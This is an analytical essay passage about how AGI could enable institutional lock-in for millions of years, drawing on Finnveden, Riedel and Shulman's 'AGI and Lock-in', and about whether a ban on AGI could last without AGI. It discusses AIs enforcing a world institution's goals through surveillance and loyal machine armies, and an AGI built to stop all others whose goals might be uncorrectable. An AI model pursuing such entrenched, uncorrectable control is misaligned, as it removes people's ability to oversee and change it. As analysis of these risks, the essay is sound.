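In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This would be a form of lock-in, which they say occurs once there is much less uncertainty about how a feature of the long-term future will turn out, for instance because powerful people and institutions have become very unlikely to change their values. A ban on certain weapons of mass destruction is one of their examples of a goal that people might preserve in this way.

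One problem for a long-lived institution is remembering what its founders wanted. Writing preserves only part of what its authors thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. An AGI could spend years learning exactly what an institution's founders meant, and the founders' successors could consult it thousands of years later. The founders could also store detailed simulations of their own brains, if such simulations become possible.

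Computers can also keep this information free of errors. If an institution stores many copies and always uses the version that most of them share, the chance that random damage corrupts a majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Keeping the copies in different places would protect against an earthquake or a fire, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

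The institution would also have to keep acting on its goals. Human officials retire, die and change their minds, but an AGI could do their jobs without ageing. Its values might still shift as it learned new things. To guard against this, Forethought suggests that before an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also give several copies slightly different information and take a majority vote.

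Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If the main military and economic powers set it up together, its loyal AIs could far outnumber those of any rebels, and it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons or a rival institution. If it governed the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies. An army of machines that shared its goals wouldn't mutiny.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would be feasible and mostly leave aside whether anyone would do it. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less certain that AIs would stay faithful to their goals. Their case depends on solving the alignment problem, which nobody has done yet. They also aren't sure how much death contributes to political change. Caplan thought succession was the main weakness of totalitarian rule, but they cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg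 in which the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age.

A ban on AGI would have to do without nearly all of this. Humans would have to interpret the treaty, carry out inspections and command the armed forces, and every few decades new people would take over. In 2300, judges might have to decide whether an unfamiliar kind of computer fell within a definition from the 2020s, and they couldn't ask the people who wrote it.

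The ban's enforcers could still use some weaker tools. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AI well below human level in some areas, or even the right combination of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability. Permitted systems could help to track chips and search for hidden data centres. An Effective Altruism Forum post on the paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists further developments that could make present choices last, including the first immortal beings and a global concentration of power. People might manage some of these without AGI. But as an institution's AIs became able to do more of its work without human officials, they would come closer to the technology it was supposed to prevent.

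The most reliable way to stop people from building AGI for a million years might therefore be to build one and have it stop all the others. But building it would itself end the moratorium, and if its makers got its goals wrong, those goals might be impossible to correct. An ordinary ban lets each generation decide whether to lift it, but later generations will have that choice only if every earlier one has kept the ban.
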